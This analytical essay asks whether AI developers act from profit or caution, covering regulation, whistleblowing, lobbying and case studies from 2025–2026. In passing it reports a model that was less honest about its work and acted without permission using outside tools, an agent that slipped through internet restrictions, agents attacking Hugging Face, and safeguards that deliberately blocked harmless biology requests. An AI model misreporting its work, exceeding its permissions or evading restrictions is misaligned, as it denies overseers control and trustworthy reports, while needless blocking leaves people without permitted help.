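Complying with a regulation can cost a developer little. SB 53 mostly requires developers to write, publish and follow safety frameworks, and the leading companies had already published theirs. Developers also decide what their frameworks say. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* notes that a large developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that finds a promised test too expensive can therefore legally remove the promise. When compliance costs this little, it doesn't show whether a company would still obey the law if breaking it were more profitable.

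A developer that breaks the law can also face more than a fine. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These older areas of law have no $1 million ceiling. The state is asking a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the risky practices, AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

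A lawsuit could hurt a developer even if the state loses. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that exchanging evidence before a trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Customers, investors and other states' lawyers would read that account. Publishing a safety framework increases the legal risk, because anything a company says about its tests can become evidence that it misled the public.

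The EU can also cut off a company's access to its market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)). If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, a two-month suspension would cost it about $1.1 billion in sales, more than the largest fine it could face in 2027.

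All these costs belong in F, so a company may obey a law with a tiny fine and still be a profit maximiser. But habit and norms probably matter too. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed more than 200 American firms about environmental penalties in 2005. Most respondents could recall a penalty against another company, and 63% said their firm had acted in response to one. The researchers concluded that most of these firms already meant to comply, and that news of a penalty mainly reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that competitors weren't getting away with cheating.

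The important cases for a forecast are those where compliance would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Evidence from rules that are cheap to follow does not show that a developer would obey an expensive rule with a small penalty.

### Who would find out?

The AI Office had 140 staff in June 2026, including 40 working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It was adding 38 more as enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. With so few inspectors, regulators depend heavily on what companies and their employees tell them.

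SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. If an employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to their treatment, the company must prove that it had legitimate, independent reasons, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. This would help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers. But the strongest protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices a skipped test may not qualify.

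The EU goes further on anonymity by letting employees and contractors report a developer through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Companies that build products on a developer's model can complain through a separate channel.

Protecting whistleblowers can raise p considerably, because many people usually know about a violation. Suppose 20 employees know that their company skipped a test, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 33%. If better protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 64%. If a report always leads to the maximum fine, either probability is high enough for the developer in the earlier example to run the test when that fine is $978 million. With a maximum fine of $1 million, neither would change the developer's decision.

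Money may encourage more people to report wrongdoing than protection does, but SB 53 offers no financial reward. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied who exposed large corporate frauds in the United States. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where those who reveal fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries.

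Governments can also pay private regulators to detect unsafe conduct, but whether this makes companies safer depends on how the regulators are paid. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies that see how much effort a private regulator puts into detection before they decide whether to be safe. If the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught, a good regulator deters unsafe conduct and so earns nothing. It then stops investing in good tests, and companies can be careless again. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment only if they miss unsafe conduct that they should have detected, so that their income doesn't depend on companies misbehaving.

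Under two laws from September 2026, California will register private AI auditors and give some of them official credentials. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce their liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A developer that pays for this benefit has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. State rules forbid auditors from having financial ties that would impair their objectivity, but an auditor still knows that a harsh report may lose it the next contract.

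### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating the hospitals and banks that use AI models can make products less safe. A regulator might prefer this approach because hospitals and banks know most about what could go wrong. In the paper's economic model, a developer first decides how much to spend on the performance and safety of a general-purpose AI model. A specialist company then improves the AI model for one use, and the two companies share the revenue.

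In a simplified example with safety alone, each point of safety brings in $1 million of revenue, which the two companies split equally. A company that adds x points pays (x²/100) million dollars, so each further point costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company stops at 25 points, because the next one would cost it more than the $0.5 million it gets back. The product ends up with 50 points, and each company makes $25 million − $6.25 million = $18.75 million.

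Now suppose that the law requires a finished product to have at least 40 points, and that only the specialist is responsible for meeting this standard. The product already exceeds the standard, but the developer now spends nothing on safety because it knows the specialist will add all 40 points. The specialist does so because it still makes $20 million − $16 million = $4 million. The developer makes $20 million, which is more than before. The rule therefore reduces the product's safety by a fifth, to 40 points.

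A stronger rule that applies to both companies avoids this. If the developer must supply at least 30 points and the finished product must have 60, each company adds 30 points and makes $30 million − $9 million = $21 million, more than it made without regulation. Neither would have added 30 points on its own, because it would have paid the full cost of the extra points and received half the benefit.

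Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rules backfire in this way for a broad class of cost functions, provided that both companies would have invested something without regulation. A rule that applies only to the developer never backfires in their model. They also assume that a regulator can measure safety and reliably punish anyone who falls short, which is optimistic for AI. Still, their result is a reason to put duties on developers, as the EU, California and New York have done. Congress would be making a mistake if it overrode the state laws and let states regulate only how businesses use AI, unless it also gave developers strong federal duties.

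### Developers help to write the rules

So far, the penalty F has been a number that the developer takes as given. In practice developers spend money to change it. Suppose a bill would force a developer to carry out safety work that costs it $2 billion in present value, and the bill has a 50% chance of passing. If a $100 million campaign would lower that chance to 40%, the developer saves an expected $200 million and comes out $100 million ahead. A profit maximiser would fund the campaign. In symbols, it chooses its political spending ℓ to minimise

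q(ℓ)·C + ℓ,

where C is the cost of complying with the bill and q(ℓ) is the chance that it passes.

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

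Several AI laws became weaker before they took effect. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after the technology industry objected. Its successor, SB 53, dropped the requirement for outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). New York's legislature first approved fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated lower ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May 2026, while Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the original in court. Companies may not have caused all of these changes, since governors also worry about jobs and tax revenue.

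Developers also write their own proposals for regulation. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines clause by clause. A government centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could abolish the state rules long before anyone knows how to run the evaluations, because there is no agreed way yet to measure a risk such as loss of control.

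Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, though it said it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state ones, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The proposal is some evidence of motives other than profit, since a company that wanted only to minimise regulation wouldn't ask for a regulator that could stop its own products. It is far from proof, because a profit maximiser might make the same proposal if it expected to pass the tests more easily than its rivals.

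The rules most likely to pass are those that developers can accept, so a high rate of compliance may only show that the law requires what companies were already doing. An analyst should look for changes in conduct when the law took effect, such as a company running a test for the first time. Forecasts that assume strict laws in 2028 also need to account for the money that companies will spend opposing them.

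AI developers do not always get the laws they want. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the objections of a large technology trade group (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Political spending works best on issues that few voters follow, and it is less suited to AI now that many voters follow it.

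Accidents can also change q. The break-in at Hugging Face led to investigations on two continents and made stricter laws more likely for every developer. A forward-looking company will count these effects among the costs of an accident, although its rivals bear some of them, just as they bear some of the lost sales.

### Chinese developers and the state

The limit model fits best in China, at least for what chatbots say, because a company whose model fails the required tests can't choose to launch it anyway and pay a fine. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. To pass the tests described in a technical standard from February 2024, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more questions. It must also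 refuse at least 95% of a set of questions on forbidden topics, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

Most of the 31 risks in that standard concern political content, discrimination, and commercial or personal rights. A national framework that China updated in September 2025 covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it is only guidance. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, including those it uses only internally. A Chinese developer may therefore be very careful about its chatbot's political content but no more careful than an American developer about whether its agents can escape a test environment.

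The state also influences decisions that have nothing to do with safety. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The training kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to American Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. A company free to consider only cost and speed would probably have used Nvidia's chips from the start. But pleasing officials can also be profitable, because the state is a customer and an investor and can close a company down.

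To predict a Chinese developer's conduct, an analyst must forecast what officials will want as well as what will sell. The Chinese state could impose strict rules on dangerous capabilities faster than Congress could, and developers would have little room to resist. It could equally tell them to catch up with the United States as fast as possible.

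## What have developers done when caution cost them money?

A developer that fears fines, resignations or lost customers may act cautiously without caring about anyone else, so its caution doesn't show how it would act if those pressures eased. To learn about motives, an analyst has to examine decisions that a pure profit maximiser would probably have made differently. Developers made a few such decisions in 2026. They have also dropped promises and skipped safety steps, and those cases deserve the same scrutiny.

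### How much can one decision reveal?

Suppose an analyst thinks a developer is equally likely to be profit-only, caring about nothing but profit, or cautious, meaning that it will give up some profit to protect outsiders. The developer then holds back a finished model. If a profit-only developer would have done this with probability 0.3 and a cautious one with probability 0.8, Bayes' rule gives

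P(cautious | hold) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

If the model was so unreliable that even a profit-only developer would have held it back with probability 0.7, the same formula gives a 53% chance that the developer is cautious, so the analyst has learned almost nothing. A release would lower that chance to 22% with the first pair of probabilities and to 40% with the second.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a degree can prove ability if less able people would find it too hard to earn. Similarly, an act can reveal something about a developer's aims if a developer with other aims would find it too expensive. Such an act is called a costly signal. Suppose holding back a model loses $500 million in profit and earns goodwill worth $300 million. A developer that cares only about profit releases the model. A developer that would pay up to $400 million to spare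 outsiders the risk holds it back, which shows that it is cautious. If the goodwill is worth $600 million instead, both developers hold the model back, and outsiders can't tell which one is cautious. Customers and governments that reward caution will get more of it, but they will find it harder to tell who would be cautious without the reward.

Many weak signs of caution don't easily add up to strong evidence. If a cautious company would hold back a release with probability 0.8 and an incautious one with probability 0.7, five independent holds would raise the probability that a company is cautious from 50% to 66%. Holds are rarely independent, because a company that benefits from looking safe has the same motive each time.

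The probabilities are judgements, and an analyst who picks them after forming an opinion of a company can reach any conclusion. The most useful evidence for choosing them is how much the caution cost the company and what else could explain the caution.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed four leading developers to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop them. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models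 were too unreliable to run such weapons.

Amodei's statement listed the Pentagon's threats, so Anthropic knew the likely consequences when it refused. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, which meant military contractors would have to cut commercial ties with it. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), but the company could lose far more from other customers leaving. Its finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", as The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports. A lawyer for the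 company said that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing to work with it (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*).

Anthropic was asking the court for urgent help, so it had a reason to give a high estimate of its losses. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its total for 2025, so the dispute didn't cripple it. But Amodei couldn't have counted on that in February.

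Profit could also explain the refusal. AI researchers overwhelmingly oppose work on autonomous weapons, so Anthropic might have lost staff who were hard to replace if it had given in. The refusal also won it admirers, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Still, refusing put billions of dollars of business sales at risk for goodwill of unknown value, which would have been a strange gamble for a company that cared only about money. If a profit-only developer would have refused with probability 0.2 and a cautious one with probability 0.7, the refusal raises the probability that Anthropic is cautious from 50% to 78%.

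*Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, Bloomberg Government, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on the companies' legal structures. OpenAI's profits can fund its parent foundation's charitable work, so its directors can present a military contract as serving the mission. Anthropic's trust exists to oversee the company and doesn't collect its profits, which makes a controversial contract harder to justify. Consistent with this, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's designation, saying that it kept similar limits. But Anthropic's founders chose its structure and control enough votes to matter more than the trust, so it is hard to separate the effect of the structure from the aims of the people who designed it.

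The refusal is also evidence about only one kind of caution, since a company can object to surveillance and unreliable weapons and still take large risks with a training run. A company can also refuse in order to keep a say in how customers use its technology, which is closer to seeking power than to being cautious.

Amodei wrote in his statement that Anthropic had earlier given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is weaker evidence because the policy was popular in Washington and keeping some of those firms out protected Anthropic's business. Anthropic has accused foreign companies of using Claude's answers to train competing models.

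The courts have since split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this ruling concerned a separate law, under which the Pentagon didn't have to show that Anthropic had a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full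 court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), and the government opposed the request five weeks later (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Contractors still can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not put on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered it to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company promised them up to $100 million in free usage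 and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The wait lasted 63 days. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so if a general release would have raised it by 10%, waiting cost about $570 million in sales. But if Anthropic had no spare chips, waiting cost it close to nothing, because each Mythos customer would have displaced a customer for an older model. Gizmodo thought limited computing power probably mattered at least as much as safety. Prices are consistent with this. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input once their credits ran out, while its successor launched in June at $10.

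The restriction may also have been good advertising. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* described it as having elements of a publicity stunt and argued that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting while its model led the field. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for cynics who regard the company's warnings as marketing, since a model supposedly too dangerous to release was on sale, with safeguards, two months later.

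Willison (2026), an independent software developer with no stake in the decision, took the danger seriously in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, and the flaws were real. But the danger is little evidence of which of the two motives Anthropic acted on, because a developer that cared only about profit also had good reason to wait. If criminals had used Claude to attack hospitals, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and perhaps a ban.

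Some weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards that a general release would need. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which is the same model as the new Mythos 5 but with such safeguards added. Separate AI systems detect risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also reported that outsiders, who were offered a reward for defeating the safeguards, had tried for over 1,000 hours without finding a general method. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic released Fable 5 anyway, saying that complete protection was probably impossible and that it aimed to make attacks slow and expensive.

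Fable 5's safeguards were deliberately too broad at first. They handed off most biology requests, including harmless ones, which must have annoyed paying scientists. Anthropic said it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if that meant blocking too much. Either a cautious company eager for revenue or one that cared only about profit but feared a scandal would have made this choice.

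Anthropic's caution would have faced a harder test if a rival had released an equally strong model in May and Anthropic had kept waiting. That apparently didn't happen. At the June launch, Anthropic said its new model beat those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Three days later the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreigners access, and it had to switch off both new models for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic later brought Fable 5 back. The order had interrupted sales when the company thought the model was safe enough to sell.

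### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled model

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) called this the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. That framework called for a halt if a model reached this level before adequate safeguards were ready, so OpenAI may simply have been following its own earlier rule.

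Anthropic had just said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By early September it had paused some training too. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) remarked that they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. In that situation a pause brings more goodwill, and it costs less if the main rival is also pausing, so a developer that cared only about profit would be more likely to pause.

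OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but limited access to its strongest hacking tools (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Later that month it again stopped training its most capable models, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Then, on 28 September, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This was a separate decision, because GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused.

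A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint gives the reasons for the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company had often launched new models.

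The cancellation probably cost OpenAI less than the timing suggests. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, OpenAI had released two cheaper models the week before, and a spokesperson said more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Even if GPT-6.1 Astra would have closed the whole gap between OpenAI's autumn revenue and its forecast, roughly $12 billion a year, cancelling it would have lost at most about $1.4 billion in sales over the six weeks or so before its replacement arrived.

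The profit-based explanation is unusually strong here, because businesses don't want an agent that conceals its mistakes and exceeds its instructions, and because another break-in would have happened during investigations on two continents. This is the case with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, in which holding a model back barely changes an analyst's opinion.

The training pause is somewhat better evidence, because customers never see unfinished models and would not have noticed if OpenAI had carried on. OpenAI's new monitoring of agents is also expensive, adding an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. But governments were watching by then, so a developer that cared only about profit might well have paid for monitoring to prevent an incident that would bring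 stricter laws.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting them off from the internet. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), Astra was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for the ability to speed up AI development, and it was again rated "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters. The September decision had therefore delayed a stronger Astra by several weeks but had not stopped the company from selling more dangerous capabilities.

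### Promises that developers dropped

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise to delay development if its leaders think both that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves several demanding safeguards for future models into the recommendations.

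Anthropic kept its safety testing and the protections on its existing models, and it added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. But previously it had to stop unless the safeguards were ready, with a narrow exception for when rivals were careless. Now it may continue unless two conditions both hold, and its own leaders judge whether they do.

The profit-based explanation is that keeping the promise had become expensive. It cost nothing in 2023, when no model was near the thresholds that would have triggered a pause. By 2026 a pause could have lasted for months, and Anthropic had just raised $30 billion from investors who expected growth. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, gave TIME a different explanation, saying that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. The race models support his argument up to a point, since a developer that drops out may leave the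 risk almost unchanged. If a profit-only developer would drop such a promise with probability 0.9 and a cautious one with probability 0.5, the change lowers the probability that Anthropic is cautious from 50% to 36%.

Two days later Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. It had given up a promise that might have stopped it from building models, but it kept one about how a customer could use them, at considerable expense. An analyst who assumes the company is simply cautious, or simply seeks profit, will get one of these decisions wrong.

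Google kept its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons until February 2025, when it deleted its whole list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including surveillance that violates international norms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already opened their models to some military or intelligence work, so Google was giving up contracts that competitors could take. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the new principles by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments on national security.

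Five months after Google dropped its promise not to do weapons work, the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. Alphabet takes in that much in about five hours, so the contract alone can't explain the decision. A profit-based explanation has to rely on larger future contracts, or on the value of pleasing an administration that had taken office two weeks before Google dropped the promise. Someone worried about catastrophic accidents might not object to weapons work at all, so the case is poor evidence about Google's caution in general. It is better evidence about promises, since Google made this one when 4,000 of its employees were protesting and dropped it when the protest was long over and keeping it had become expensive.

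OpenAI narrowed its own framework in April 2025 by no longer treating persuasion and manipulation as a danger to test for before release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether the company was simply pursuing revenue. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the change seemed reasonable, because such risks are hard to measure before release and the company could address them through its terms of service.

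### Releases without a safety report

Musk's xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, the report on safety tests that developers usually publish with a new model. Researchers at two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly criticised xAI. The company had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and had missed its own May deadline for the final version. It published the finished framework and a short report on Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

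Neglecting a cheap precaution can be much stronger evidence about a developer's motives than taking one. Writing up safety tests, for example, costs little compared with training a model. Suppose a profit-only developer skips the report with probability 0.4, because few customers read it, and a cautious developer skips it with probability 0.05. If a developer is initially judged 50% likely to be cautious, skipping the report lowers that probability to 11%, while publishing it raises the probability only to 61%.

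The rival explanation is that xAI was a young company in a hurry, with no routine for writing such reports. It may also have run tests that it didn't publish. OpenAI had also released a model without a system card that April, GPT-4.1, telling a reporter that it was "not a frontier model" (TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025)). A cautious developer might exempt its less capable models to save effort, so this omission is weaker evidence than xAI's, which concerned its flagship model.

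xAI lost very little by skipping the report. The Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million five days after Grok 4 came out. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish such a report when they release a new frontier model, so publishing one is now even weaker evidence of good intentions.

### Permission to match a careless rival

Some developers have written into their frameworks that they may relax their safeguards if a competitor's model lacks them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the 13 frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found that at least six mentioned or implied such a comparison with competitors.

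Anthropic later broadened its clause. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would press the US government to regulate.

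In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows weaker safeguards if a rival has released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that statement in September, though it kept a similar idea for the security of its models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with what is already available, which could include competitors' models.

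Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses by arguing that one developer's safeguards achieve little if a similar model without them is on the market. This is plausible for terrorism, because a terrorist needs only one unprotected model, but it fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose the lack of a certain safeguard in a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year. A careless rival with 20 million users would cause 20 cases a year. If a developer with 900 million users dropped the safeguard in response, it would add 900 more.

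Developers may also misjudge their competitors. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to measure even their own models' dangerous abilities, and that a rival may keep some safeguards secret. Small concessions can also accumulate, as NASA's did before the Challenger disaster. An airline would be very unlikely to argue to its regulator that it deserves looser rules because a competitor has had more fatal crashes.

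These clauses resemble Polborn's race model, in which every player loosens the limits on its technology until they match those of the least careful player. The clauses are weak evidence of motive, because a developer that cares about humanity but thinks it is useless to hold back alone would want one too. The conditions attached to them are stronger evidence, because a developer that cares only about profit has little reason to promise to announce the change, stay safer than its rival or campaign for regulation, unless it expects never to keep those promises.

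### The White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, including promises to test their models, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies.

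A company got a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers independently and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
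| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Companies did well where keeping a commitment also helped sales. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, and OpenAI was among those that didn't. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report problems. They averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no such models and got the points automatically.

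The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies probably protect their weights but don't publish how, because a description could help a thief. Even a pure profit maximiser would guard them, since a thief who copied them would get the company's most valuable product for free. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low one doesn't prove a broken promise.

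A high score doesn't prove that the promise made a difference either, because the study doesn't compare the companies' conduct with what they were doing before they signed. The earliest signatories averaged 69% and the September 2023 group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business, which would mean that companies mostly promised what they were going to do anyway.

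### What outsiders don't see

Companies announce their cautious decisions but seldom their careless ones. Suppose a developer makes 20 difficult safety decisions in a year, five cautiously and 15 carelessly. It publicises all the cautious ones, and outsiders discover one in ten of the careless ones. They will see five cautious decisions and on average 1.5 careless ones, so the developer will appear cautious about 77% of the time when the true figure is 25%.

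OpenAI was slow to disclose incidents with its agents in 2026. Three days before the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Sam Altman admitted that it had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in reporting them, and said it was prioritising the most severe ones (Boston 25 News (2026)). By then, outsiders had been judging the company on an incomplete list of incidents for two months.

Selection also weakens the evidence from true announcements. A profit-only developer that holds back a model for the sake of its reputation will always announce the hold, since otherwise it gains nothing. A cautious developer might say nothing four times in ten, for instance to avoid alarming investors. If the probability of a hold is still 0.3 for the profit-only developer and 0.8 for the cautious one, the probabilities of an announced hold are 0.3 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The announcement then raises the probability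 that the developer is cautious from 50% to 62%, while observing the hold directly would have raised it to 73%.

Companies don't always announce their cautious decisions. Anthropic confirmed its six-week delay in training its next model only after employees had talked to a reporter, and outsiders don't hear about risky plans that a company's engineers never propose. Reporters also look for scandals, and changes to a published framework are easy to find because anyone can compare the two versions. Broken promises may therefore be better documented than unsafe decisions about which a company had made no promise. Nobody knows how far these biases offset each other.

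An analyst can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which decisions to count, and then counting all of them. One could check each major model release for a safety report, or follow every company that received the same request. The Pentagon's demand is valuable evidence because four developers faced it at about the same time and outsiders know who they were, so they can see the companies that gave way as well as the one that refused.

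## How can these influences be represented in a prediction?

To predict a developer's next decision, an analyst needs a record of its past decisions and a method for turning motives, habits and pressures into a forecast. One common method keeps profit maximisation and adds other motives to it. Others replace profit maximisation with limits, routines or negotiation, or leave out motives and base the forecast on how often developers have done something before. Methods that explain the past equally well can still give different forecasts for the next release.

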